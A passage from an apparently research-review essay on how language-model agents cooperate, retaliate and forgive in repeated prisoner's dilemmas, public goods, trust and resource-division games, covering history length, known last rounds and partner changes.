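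None of the later studies repeats Akata and colleagues' test with a recent model. A simple version would use a partner that cooperates for a few rounds, defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game. Comparing this with an otherwise identical partner that never defects would show how much of the model's later defection is a reaction to the partner's. One of Affonso's scripts comes close, as it defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-tat. But if the model retaliates, the script defects again, so the model may face more than one defection.

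### When punishment costs something

In all of these games, retaliating earns the model at least as much in that round as forgiving would. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied a game in which punishing others reduces the punisher's own earnings. Groups of four agents received 20 tokens each per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so a contribution raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. After seeing what the others had given, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 away from any of them. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

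Teo looked for retaliation by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. Across the six model sizes, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. Teo concludes that the agents weren't retaliating.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the agents may not have been told that anyone had punished them. The prompt that Teo prints for this decision lists only what each member contributed in the current round, not earlier punishments. The punishments were also anonymous, so even an agent that was told about them couldn't have identified which member to retaliate against.

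The agents paid to punish others, but often punished those who had contributed more. This was the pattern at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, while the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors. The chance to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered those of the Qwen groups by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

### What this means for dividing a resource

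The results carry over best to division games under the proportional split rule. In the earlier hats-and-books example, each agent got 100 if both cooperated and 55 if both were greedy. If only one was greedy, it got 105 and the other got 50. Subtracting 50 from each payoff and dividing by 5 gives 10, 1, 11 and 0. Pal and colleagues used these payoffs in one of their additional experiments, the one with the smallest positive cost of cooperating.

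When cooperation required giving up little, Claude and GPT-5 played Forgiver, while Gemini and GPT-4o played win-stay lose-shift. If they used the same strategies to divide hats and books, Claude and GPT-5 would respond to a greedy claim by claiming everything once, then return to a fair division. Gemini and GPT-4o would keep claiming everything even after their partner went back to fair claims. This is only a rough prediction, since a model that has to name quantities of hats and books may not play the game as a choice between two options.

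Dividing hats and books would also test grudges better than the game GPT-4 played in Akata and colleagues' study, because a grudge gains the agent less. Suppose the partner is greedy in round one and fair for the next nine. An agent that claims everything from then on earns 995 points, only 4% more than the 955 it would earn by retaliating once. In Akata and colleagues' game, the same grudge earned 22% more. If a model still refused to forgive when dividing hats and books, the refusal would be harder to explain by the points it gained.

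In the demand game, an agent may not need to change its demand to forgive, because demanding 50 both blocks a greedy claim and accepts a fair one. An agent holding a grudge would have to demand more than half after its partner had returned to 50. Both would then get nothing, and the agent would lose 50 units in each such round. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting nine times against a cooperative partner, but demanding more than half for nine rounds of the demand game would earn it nothing.

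## Does a longer record of past rounds help or harm?

In social dilemmas, language models usually cooperate more when the prompt shows a round or two of history than when it shows none. As the record grows further, many cooperate much less. The content of the record seems to matter more than its length, since a long record of cooperation helps and a long record of conflict makes cooperation hard to restart. GPT-4 never forgave a partner that defected once, and its prompt included that defection in every later round.

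### From no history to eighty rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of history length, *The Memory Curse*. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. In the prompt, they told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round after each one, and asked them to maximize their long-run payoff and write out brief reasoning before each move. The researchers tested seven open-weight models in four games, and ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

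The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. The second is a public goods game in which three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, but the lower claimant gets 2 extra and the higher claimant loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the Trust Game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Under the printed rules, only one of the two players can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. That player gets 20 points and its partner gets none.

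The table shows how often the agents cooperated in seven of the 28 model-game settings, in percent.

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
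| Llama 3.3 (70B), public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B), Trust Game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

With five rounds of history, the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had already dropped to 36.2% in the prisoner's dilemma, so even a fairly short record can reduce cooperation. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of that game at every history length from 1 to 80, but its cooperation collapsed in the Trust Game. The effect therefore depends on the game as well as the model.

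Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 settings as "cursed" and the other ten as immune. Their dividing line, 95% cooperation, is crude. It classes Mistral's small drop in the Trust Game as a curse but Qwen as immune in the same game, even though Qwen's cooperation dips to 90.2% with ten rounds of history. But a more direct comparison supports their conclusion. Cooperation was lower with eighty rounds of history than with two in all 18 cursed settings, and it fell by more than 20 percentage points in all but three of them, all Mistral's.

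The settings where a longer record did no harm are harder to interpret. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma once they could see any history. Their records therefore contained almost no defections, so these games can't show whether the models would have forgiven one.

Three runs per setting is also very few when the outcome varies this much. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time with ten rounds of history and 66.6% of the time with twenty, where the standard deviation was 43 points. Two fully cooperative runs and one in which cooperation collapsed early would produce roughly the twenty-round figures.

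Most of the division experiments with language models last between five and twenty rounds, so their agents could never see eighty past rounds. For these experiments, the differences between two, five and ten rounds of history matter more. But Liu and colleagues' rates are averages over very long games, and cooperation eroded as the games went on, so a ten-round game may end before much of the damage appears. With eighty rounds of history, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 134 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma when early rounds were weighted more heavily and 114 when all rounds counted equally. Steady cooperation would have earned 200 points a round, and steady defection 100.

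### How one defection could keep causing trouble

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a long record preserves a defection together with the replies it provoked. Suppose A defects by accident in round 10, B retaliates in round 11, A retaliates in turn in round 12, and both cooperate from round 13. If they see only the past two rounds, these defections are gone from their prompts by round 15. If they see the past eighty, at least one remains until round 92, and any new defection stays in their prompts for eighty rounds after it happens.

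The length of the record matters because the agents' reactions become part of the record they react to. Suppose two agents always cooperate when their record is clean, but each cooperates with a probability of only 80% when it contains any defection. The chance that both cooperate in a given round is then 64% until the record is clean again. Clearing a two-round record takes two such rounds in a row, which has a 41% chance, while clearing an eighty-round record takes eighty in a row, which will practically never happen.

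But a longer record could also make forgiveness easier. One defection is half of a two-round record but just over 1% of an eighty-round record, so an agent that judges its partner by its overall cooperation rate should hardly react to it in the longer record. A long record should therefore help such agents as long as the defection stays isolated, but hurt agents that respond to any defection they can see, because their retaliation soon adds more defections to the record.

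### Inventing a better past

To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, Liu and colleagues kept the record at eighty rounds in the Trust Game but replaced the oldest rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates with those for genuine records.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
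|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% |

In each of the last three columns, the models saw eighty rounds, so prompt length can't explain the differences between the columns. This comparison is the study's strongest test. The study also shows that a long record can be better than a short one, because all five models cooperated more when 78 invented rounds came before the two real ones than when they saw the two real rounds alone.

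However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing old defections, because it also adds dozens of rounds of perfect cooperation. The invented rounds are also always the oldest. When half the record was invented, most of the models cooperated little more than when all of it was real, but this could be because recent rounds count for more or because forty rounds of conflict are enough to keep cooperation low whatever the other rounds contain.

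A variation in the traveler's dilemma partly addresses the first problem. The researchers filled the past rounds with a mix of the highest and lowest claims, based on what the agents had actually claimed. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time with this mixed history and 41.8% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative. The two Llama models almost always cooperated in both versions.

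### Fewer words about cooperation

The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of what changes as the record grows. They wrote less about working together, but they didn't write as if they held a growing grudge. Liu and colleagues counted cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual", and defensive ones such as "betray" and "risk". With eighty rounds of history instead of two, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words per thousand and slightly fewer defensive ones. Defensive language also stayed about the same in the other four models they analyzed.

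A second count compares forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation" with terms about risk and past patterns. With eighty rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in immune settings and 34% in cursed ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking ahead protects a model from a bad record.

The causation could easily run the other way. Two agents that have cooperated for eighty rounds have good reason to write about maintaining "mutual cooperation", which the paper counts as forward-looking. The word lists are also crude. They count "consistently" as a word about risk and past patterns, but in one of the paper's own examples of stable cooperation, a Llama 4 Scout agent observes that both players have consistently made the highest claim.

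Some of the reasoning gives little evidence about motives. In the last round of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire explanation was a copy of the previous round's result, in which all three players had defected. It then defected again. By then it seems to have been continuing a pattern rather than punishing anyone.

### Short memories against long ones

Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw eighty past rounds of the Trust Game with one that saw only two. For all five models they tested, the agent with the longer record cooperated less, as we would expect if a long record causes the harm. The gap was widest for Llama 4 Scout, which cooperated 4.2% of the time with the long record and 32.3% with the short one. However, the short-record agent was always Player 1, and the two roles have different payoffs, so part of the gap may come from the role.

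The three-player public goods game avoids that problem, but its results vary more. A GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short record cooperated 37.7% of the time when grouped with two long-record copies, which cooperated 5.0% of the time. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap was under one percentage point, and groups with one or two long-record agents cooperated more than groups with none.

This comparison also shows how unstable averages over three runs can be. In the main results, groups of only long-record GPT-OSS-20B agents cooperated 5.2% of the time. Here, they cooperated 21.2% of the time in the same setting, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

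Liu and colleagues don't report separate earnings for the two agents, so these results don't show that the forgetful agent does better. An agent that keeps cooperating while its partner defects usually gets the game's lowest payoff. In a division game, a short record could likewise make an agent easier to exploit if its partner is greedy every few rounds.

### Does reasoning make it worse?

Liu and colleagues repeated all the games with a prompt that asked only for a move, without reasoning. With eighty rounds of history, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time in the Trust Game under this prompt, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. They conclude that reasoning tends to amplify the curse, partly because agents list past defections when they reason.

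That example comes from a list showing, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm. Across all 28 settings with eighty rounds of history, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in seven and lower in four. In the public goods game, Gemma never cooperated without reasoning but cooperated 53.0% of the time with it. Removing reasoning barely helped GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated 25.3% of the time without reasoning and 20.6% with it. The GPT-OSS models were trained to reason before they answer, so an instruction to output only the move may not have stopped them from reasoning.

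Models that didn't reason also seem to have become more rigid rather than more forgiving. Many of their cooperation rates are close to 0% or 100% at nearly every history length, as if the agents kept repeating their initial choice.

The results for three rounds of history look odd. Without reasoning, Gemma cooperated 79.2% of the time in the public goods game with three rounds of history, but 0% of the time with any other length. With reasoning, it cooperated at a similar rate, 71.0%, with three rounds. Llama 3.3 and Mistral show comparable jumps, so the researchers may have mistakenly left reasoning on in the three-round runs meant to exclude it. This wouldn't affect the comparison at eighty rounds.

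### Training a model to look ahead

To test whether forward-looking reasoning can prevent the collapse, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 examples of it from six models' play in the public goods game. Another model rated how forward-looking each example was, and a keyword filter removed doubtful cases. The training changed only a small set of added weights.

With eighty rounds of history, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma it rose from 16.6% to 95.9%, but between an eighth and a quarter of the runs fell to low claims at some other history lengths. The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming hardly changed.

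The model saw only public goods games in training, so it must have learned something more general than the right answer to one game, but that could be "always cooperate". Although the researchers didn't select training examples by the move the agent chose, 98% of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation. A fairer comparison would be to train a second copy of the model on equally cooperative examples that reason only about the past.

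The tuned model also played against copies of itself, which almost never defected, so these games can't show whether it would forgive a defection or even notice one. An agent that always cooperates would get the same near-perfect scores, but a greedy partner could exploit it indefinitely. Training an agent to reward cooperation and punish greed in splitting games is harder.

### Deleting the record in the middle of a game

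If agents keep retaliating because of old defections in the record, deleting those defections should let cooperation return. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* with two small OpenAI models and two of Google's Flash models. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. At round 14, the researchers removed the program's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control.

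Cooperation fell by 5.4 percentage points in the control games after round 14, by 5.1 when the defections disappeared, by 4.4 with three rounds left, and by 7.0 with seven rounds left. The researchers conclude that by round 14 the models had settled into a pattern of retaliation that continued after the evidence for it was gone.

The experiment gives little reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' explanation, though. The partner kept defecting, so the agents had no reason to start cooperating again. Even a record cut to three or seven rounds showed a partner that had defected every time. Some agents also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in their prompts after the deletion and could remind them of earlier rounds.

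The averages also include agents that received no game history. Among agents that did see the history, cooperation fell by 10.0 points in the control games and by 4.2 points when the defections were deleted, which suggests that deletion may have helped a little. But among agents without the history, cooperation fell by 0.7 points in the control games and by 6.0 points in the deletion games, a gap almost as large in the opposite direction. Deletion couldn't have affected these agents, so a difference of this size can evidently arise by chance.

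Monoli and colleagues also report that cooperation dropped by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 among those that didn't. The control games show a similar difference, so this isn't evidence that reflections prevented a recovery after deletion. A better test would delete the record, including the reflections, after a partner had stopped defecting.

### One more round can change the strategy

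Small changes in history length can matter too. Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to their five models instead of only the last one. Four of the models always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, whatever had happened before it. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier.

This response is better described as late retaliation for an unpunished defection than as a grudge. It would hardly ever affect Claude's own games, because it requires Claude to cooperate immediately after being exploited, and in this experiment Claude always defected at that point.

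Llama 3.3 seems to have become more lenient with the extra round of history. The paper contradicts itself on the details, but it describes the model as very cooperative overall and, in one place, as willing to cooperate unless its partner exploited it twice in a row. That resembles tit-for-two-tats, a strategy that needs two rounds of memory to tell an isolated lapse from a repeated one. A partner facing this strategy can be greedy every other round without being punished.

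A longer record doesn't always make a model more suspicious. Pal and colleagues cite a case from Fontana and colleagues' games in which Llama 2 could see all 100 rounds and played against a program that always defected. Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50.

### How much history helps people?

Liu and colleagues compare their results with those of *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 368 students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. In each round, a student played a random, anonymous member of the group and saw a record of between zero and four of their previous rounds together. Because partners were anonymous, students could rely only on this record, not on their own memory of a partner.

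Without any record, cooperation fell to about 10%. It was highest when students saw two past rounds, at about 60% in the second half of the session, which was significantly higher than when they saw none or four. The students reacted more strongly to past defections than to past cooperation. But those who saw only cooperation were less likely to defect when the record was longer.

Ma and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for the chance that a typical player cooperates with another of the same type. If the player sees *L* past rounds and the partner cooperated in *n* of them, the chance is

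(*n*/*L*)^(*αL*) × (1 − *σ*^*L*)

with *α* = 0.097 and *σ* = 0.30 giving the best fit. The first part falls as the record grows, unless it is spotless, and the second part rises. The table gives the results for records of two and four rounds.

| Partner's record | 2 rounds shown | 4 rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| No defections | 91% | 99% |
| One defection | 80% | 89% |
| Defected half the time | 80% | 76% |

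By this formula, a longer record makes people more tolerant of a single defection and harms cooperation only after defections have become common. The effect of memory can therefore differ even within one experiment, depending on how common defections are.

The resemblance to language models is fairly loose. The students never saw more than four past rounds, whereas some of the models' largest declines came between ten and eighty. The best record length for the models also varied with the game, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better in the Trust Game when it saw three past rounds than when it saw two.

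### Old information without any greed

A long record can do harm even when agents have nothing to forgive. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network, each with three neighbors. In every round, two neighbors each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, so neither could profit at the other's expense.

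By the end, agents in decentralized networks matched 99.6% of the time if they remembered two interactions and 85.2% if they remembered ten. In networks with more tightly knit neighborhoods, the longer memory lowered the rate from 94.2% to 89.1%. Longer memories also left more rival letters in use. The likely reason is that agents kept taking account of choices their neighbors had since abandoned.

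Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple learning rules. In fictitious play, a player expects its partner to choose each option as often as it has in the past, and picks the best reply. The other rule is to repeat whatever has worked well. Fictitious play matched the agents' choices more closely. This is relevant to the demand game, where two agents also have to find compatible moves.

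### What would happen after one greedy demand?

None of Liu and colleagues' four dilemmas is a demand game. The traveler's dilemma looks most similar, since both players name an amount at the same time, but its players are tempted to claim less than their partner, while players in a demand game are tempted to claim more. What follows is therefore a prediction.

Suppose A and B split 100 units equally for nine rounds. In round 10, A demands 70, then goes back to 50. That demand is gone from B's prompt by round 13 if the prompt includes only the last two rounds, but it stays through round 90 if the prompt includes the last eighty. If Liu and colleagues' mechanism carries over, the agents should return to an equal split more reliably with the shorter record.

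The prediction is clearest under the proportional split rule, where retaliating means claiming everything. In the hats-and-books game, an agent that cooperates gives up 5 points and its partner gains 50, so two agents that cooperate with probability *p* each earn an average of 55 + 45*p* points a round. If they cooperated at the rates GPT-OSS-20B did in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, they would each average 96 points with two rounds of history and 64 with eighty. The actual drop might well be smaller, because cooperating in that prisoner's dilemma meant giving up 100 points for every 200 the partner gained, a much larger share.

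In the demand game, it is less clear how B would respond to the bad rounds it remembers. A cautious B might lower its demand to 30, which would reward A if A demanded 70 again. A suspicious B might demand more than half and leave both with nothing. If B repeats its demand of 50, the equal split returns in round 11, however much history B can see.

Fictitious play leads to the opposite prediction. Suppose B expects A to demand 70 as often as it has in the visible record, and chooses between demanding 50 and 30. Demanding 30 always succeeds, so it earns 30. Demanding 50 succeeds only when A demands 50, so it earns 50 × (1 − *g*) on average, where *g* is the share of visible rounds in which A demanded 70. Demanding 50 is better as long as *g* is below 40%.

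After A's one greedy demand, *g* is 50% in a two-round record, and B concedes, but it is only 10% in a ten-round record, and B holds firm. The longer record keeps a single lapse from ending the equal split, but it also makes B slower to concede to a partner that stays greedy. If all the earlier rounds were fair, B would concede after five greedy rounds with a ten-round record and after 33 with a full eighty-round record. Over those 33 rounds, B would forgo 990 units that it could have had by demanding 30 from the start.

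Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma can't show which prediction is right when agents divide a resource, because defecting is the best reply in that game whatever the record contains. The scripted demand game proposed earlier could test the predictions if the partner were greedy only once and researchers varied the number of past rounds in the model's prompt.

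## Does reciprocity survive a known last round or a change of partner?

Retaliation deters greed only if the same two agents will meet again. No agent can retaliate against a greedy move in the last round, and an agent that changes partners every round cannot punish the one that exploited it. Some language models treat a known last round like any other, while others defect as soon as it arrives. Changing partners reduces cooperation in more of the models.

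### The tenth round of ten

Affonso told his models how many rounds each game would last and which round they were in. The table shows cooperation rates (in percent) for some of them in his ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
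| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro's percentages work out to cooperation in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten, so chance can't explain the drop. Affonso presents this as a trait of Google's newest models, but GPT-4.1 did almost the same. The Claude models also varied, and Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate nearly halved in the last round.

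Claude Opus 4.6's 56.9% cooperation rate in round ten may be close to full reciprocity. By their descriptions, eight of the 13 scripts it faced in the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, keep cooperating with a partner that does the same. The other five defect at least some of the time. An agent that cooperated with the first eight to the end and defected against the other five would have a 62% cooperation rate in round ten. Affonso also reports that the larger Claude models cooperated in every round with the script that always cooperates, although defecting in round ten would have earned 5 points instead of 3 at no risk.

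He measures the effect of the ending as the change from round nine to round ten, which is slightly positive for Opus 4.6. This leaves out the decline from 79.2% in round five to 55.6% in round nine. The model may have been giving up on the hostile scripts or defecting early in anticipation of the end. Separate rates for each script would distinguish between these explanations.

Affonso also notes that people cooperate only 10 to 20% of the time in the final round. But people in those experiments play other people, many of whom also defect near the end. None of the scripts he describes depends on how many rounds remain, so the larger models never faced a partner that defected in round ten because it was the last.

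### Ten rounds between models

Pal and colleagues had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other and themselves, which made 15 pairings. Every model cooperated throughout when told that the interaction would last at least ten rounds. When they were told that it would last ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (70B) cooperated to the end. GPT-5 scored 32 points against each of these four, and they scored 27.

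This test isolates the effect of the last round better than Affonso's, because every pair reached round ten without a defection. In Affonso's games, a model might have defected in round ten because its partner had defected in round nine. His results cover more kinds of partner, but they mix the prisoner's dilemma with other games.

The instructions also differed. Pal and colleagues asked for only a letter, but they ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, so it could work through the problem before answering. Affonso's prompt gave the round number and the total together, as in "round 1 of 10", while Pal and colleagues put the total near the top of the prompt and the current round at the bottom, so a model had to connect the two.

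Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, but Affonso's published table of last-round results leaves it out, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models and how much from differences between the study designs.

### Principle or oversight?

Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate in round ten because they value cooperation for its own sake. Their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in that round. He concedes that they may instead just tend not to apply backward induction.

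However, an agent can defect in the last round without backward induction, just by noticing that no round follows. Backward induction begins with the next step, defecting in round nine as well. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro shows a drop in cooperation in round nine.

Stopping after one step, and so defecting only in round ten, isn't necessarily a mistake. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that does this earns 32 points, while one that defects in rounds nine and ten earns 30. But against a partner that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects, the agent earns 28 by defecting only in round ten and 30 by defecting in both rounds. GPT-5 faced such a partner when it played itself, and each copy finished with 28.

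For small models, an oversight is the more plausible explanation. Teo found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept contributing its usual amount in the final round of a public goods game, even when told in the prompt that the round was the last. This happened at all but one setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The model did respond to general information about the game's length, but it did not infer what the ending implied for the current round.

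Inability is a less convincing explanation for Claude Opus 4.6, since the older GPT-4.1 acted on the ending almost every time. Opus 4.6 may still have failed to consider that nobody could punish it in round ten, or it may have considered this and cooperated anyway. Affonso has published the models' reasoning, so researchers could count how often Opus 4.6 noted the lack of punishment and then cooperated.

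A settled disposition to cooperate should also appear in games with only one round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in single-round dilemmas, and all the recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected nearly every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games. This counts against a general disposition to cooperate in Sonnet 4.5, though the prompt told the models to maximize their own points, which may have overridden it. The study didn't include either Opus model.

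People tend to defect earlier as they gain experience of games with a fixed end. *SODE* (2026) proposes testing whether language models learn this too by recording the round of the first defection over a series of games. If the first defection comes earlier from one game to the next, the agents are probably learning to reason backwards from the last round. The models tested by Affonso and by Pal and colleagues couldn't learn this way because each new game started with an empty record.

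An agent that cooperates in the last round can be exploited, whatever the cause of its cooperation. If its partner defects in round ten, the agent gets 0 points in that round instead of 1.

### When the end is uncertain

A fixed end can affect agents only if they know about it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma but were not told its length, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The paper's first version compared this with the prediction for a game with a known ending. A later version corrects the error, since sustained cooperation can be rational for players who expect the game to continue.

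Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond to a stated chance that the game will end after each round. Cooperation should become harder to sustain as this chance rises, because a defector can expect fewer future rounds of retaliation. With their payoffs, even the threat of permanent retaliation only just deters defection when the chance of ending is 50%.

They again described an invented previous round and asked for the next move 50 times. The table shows how often three models cooperated in the situations where their answers changed most.

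| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first move | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after both defected | GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | GPT-5, after both defected | GPT-4o, after both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 24 | 43 | 50 | 17 |
| 10% | 45 | 32 | 42 | 49 | 17 |
| 20% | 30 | 10 | 39 | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 9 | 32 | 13 |

Gemini and GPT-5 became less tolerant as the expected game got shorter, roughly as theory predicts. At a 50% chance of ending, Gemini opened with cooperation only 20% of the time, so two copies would both open with cooperation in 4% of games. GPT-4o's answers varied without a clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at all four ending probabilities, and Llama 3.3 played grim trigger with hardly any variation. None of the five models cooperated immediately after being exploited.

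Claude plays the same way however long the game is likely to last, which loses it few points in long games but could lose it many in short ones. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, a partner facing Forgiver can expect 301 points from always defecting and 300 from always cooperating, so it has almost nothing to gain by defecting. If the chance is 50%, the partner can expect 7.3 points from always defecting instead of 6, while Claude's expected total falls from 6 points to 0.7.

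Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted their strategies to the probability, but those strategies weren't Nash equilibria at any of the four probabilities. Llama always played grim trigger, which was a Nash equilibrium at all four.

Pal and colleagues note that in experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4, an older model, defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a tiny chance that the game would end. GPT-4o and the other newer models kept cooperating with each other in the equivalent test.

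### A new partner every round

Changing partners removes direct retaliation even if the game goes on. Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms that could make cooperation rational for selfish agents:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents get new partners at random every round and see what those partners did recently.
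- **Mediation:** agents can let a third party move for them. Its plan is public, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments between them that depend on their moves.

The researchers tested each mechanism in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

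The table shows their average payoffs, rescaled so that 0% is what agents earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate. In the first reputation column, agents see only their partner's record. In the second, they also see the records of the agents their partner has played, and so on.

| Game | Single round | Same partner | New partners, own record | New partners, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
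| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| All four | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Repetition therefore produced about 59% of the possible gain from cooperation, and changing partners cut this to between 23% and 32%. The real loss may be larger, because payoffs in the trust game are a poor measure of reciprocity. If the first player cooperates, the two players together get 20 points whether or not the second player shares them, so the average payoff measures only how often the first player cooperates. Without the trust game, the average is 49% with the same partner and 21% or 16% with new ones.

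The models did slightly worse with the fuller record, though in theory it should have helped. Suppose B defects against A because A was greedy, and B's next partner is C. B looks greedy if C sees only B's record, but C can tell that B was punishing A if it also sees A's record. However, the models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so a justified punishment could easily set off further defections.

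In the reputation condition, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations and never gave reciprocity as a reason.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. Raising it from 70% to 90% made little difference to agents that kept the same partner. With new partners and the simpler record, the score fell from 54% to 32% as the chance rose, the opposite of what theory predicts. With the fuller record, the score showed no steady trend.

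*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that a known last round can rule out cooperation even with a perfect reputation system. In the game it analyzes, agents can give up some of their own payoff to help others, and everyone sees the full history. If all the agents know when the game ends, the only outcome consistent with backward induction is that nobody ever helps.

Mediation and contracts don't depend on later rounds, and they achieved more of the possible gain than repetition did, about 70% and 80% respectively. An enforceable contract that makes agents pay for overclaiming could therefore protect a fair split even in the last round, although Tewolde and colleagues didn't test a division game.

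### How a division game should end

Whether a greedy move earns more than a fair one in the last round depends on the payoff rule. The table shows what an agent earns from each move in that round. In the demand game, agents divide 100 units, and the fair claim is 50 and the greedy claim is 70.

| Game | Partner is fair: fair / greedy move | Partner is greedy: fair / greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
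| Hats and books, proportional rule | 100 / 105 | 50 / 55 |
| Demand game | 50 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the last round of the hats-and-books game, nobody can punish an agent for taking the extra 5 points. In the demand game, the clash itself is the punishment, so a fair split doesn't depend on the threat of punishment in a later round.

If Gemini 3 Pro plays as theory suggests, it should therefore claim everything in the last round of the hats-and-books game but still ask for 50 in the last round of the demand game. Claude Opus 4.6 might well end fairly in both. Fair demands in the last round of a demand game would then be weak evidence of an agent's character, because a purely selfish agent has reason to make them too.

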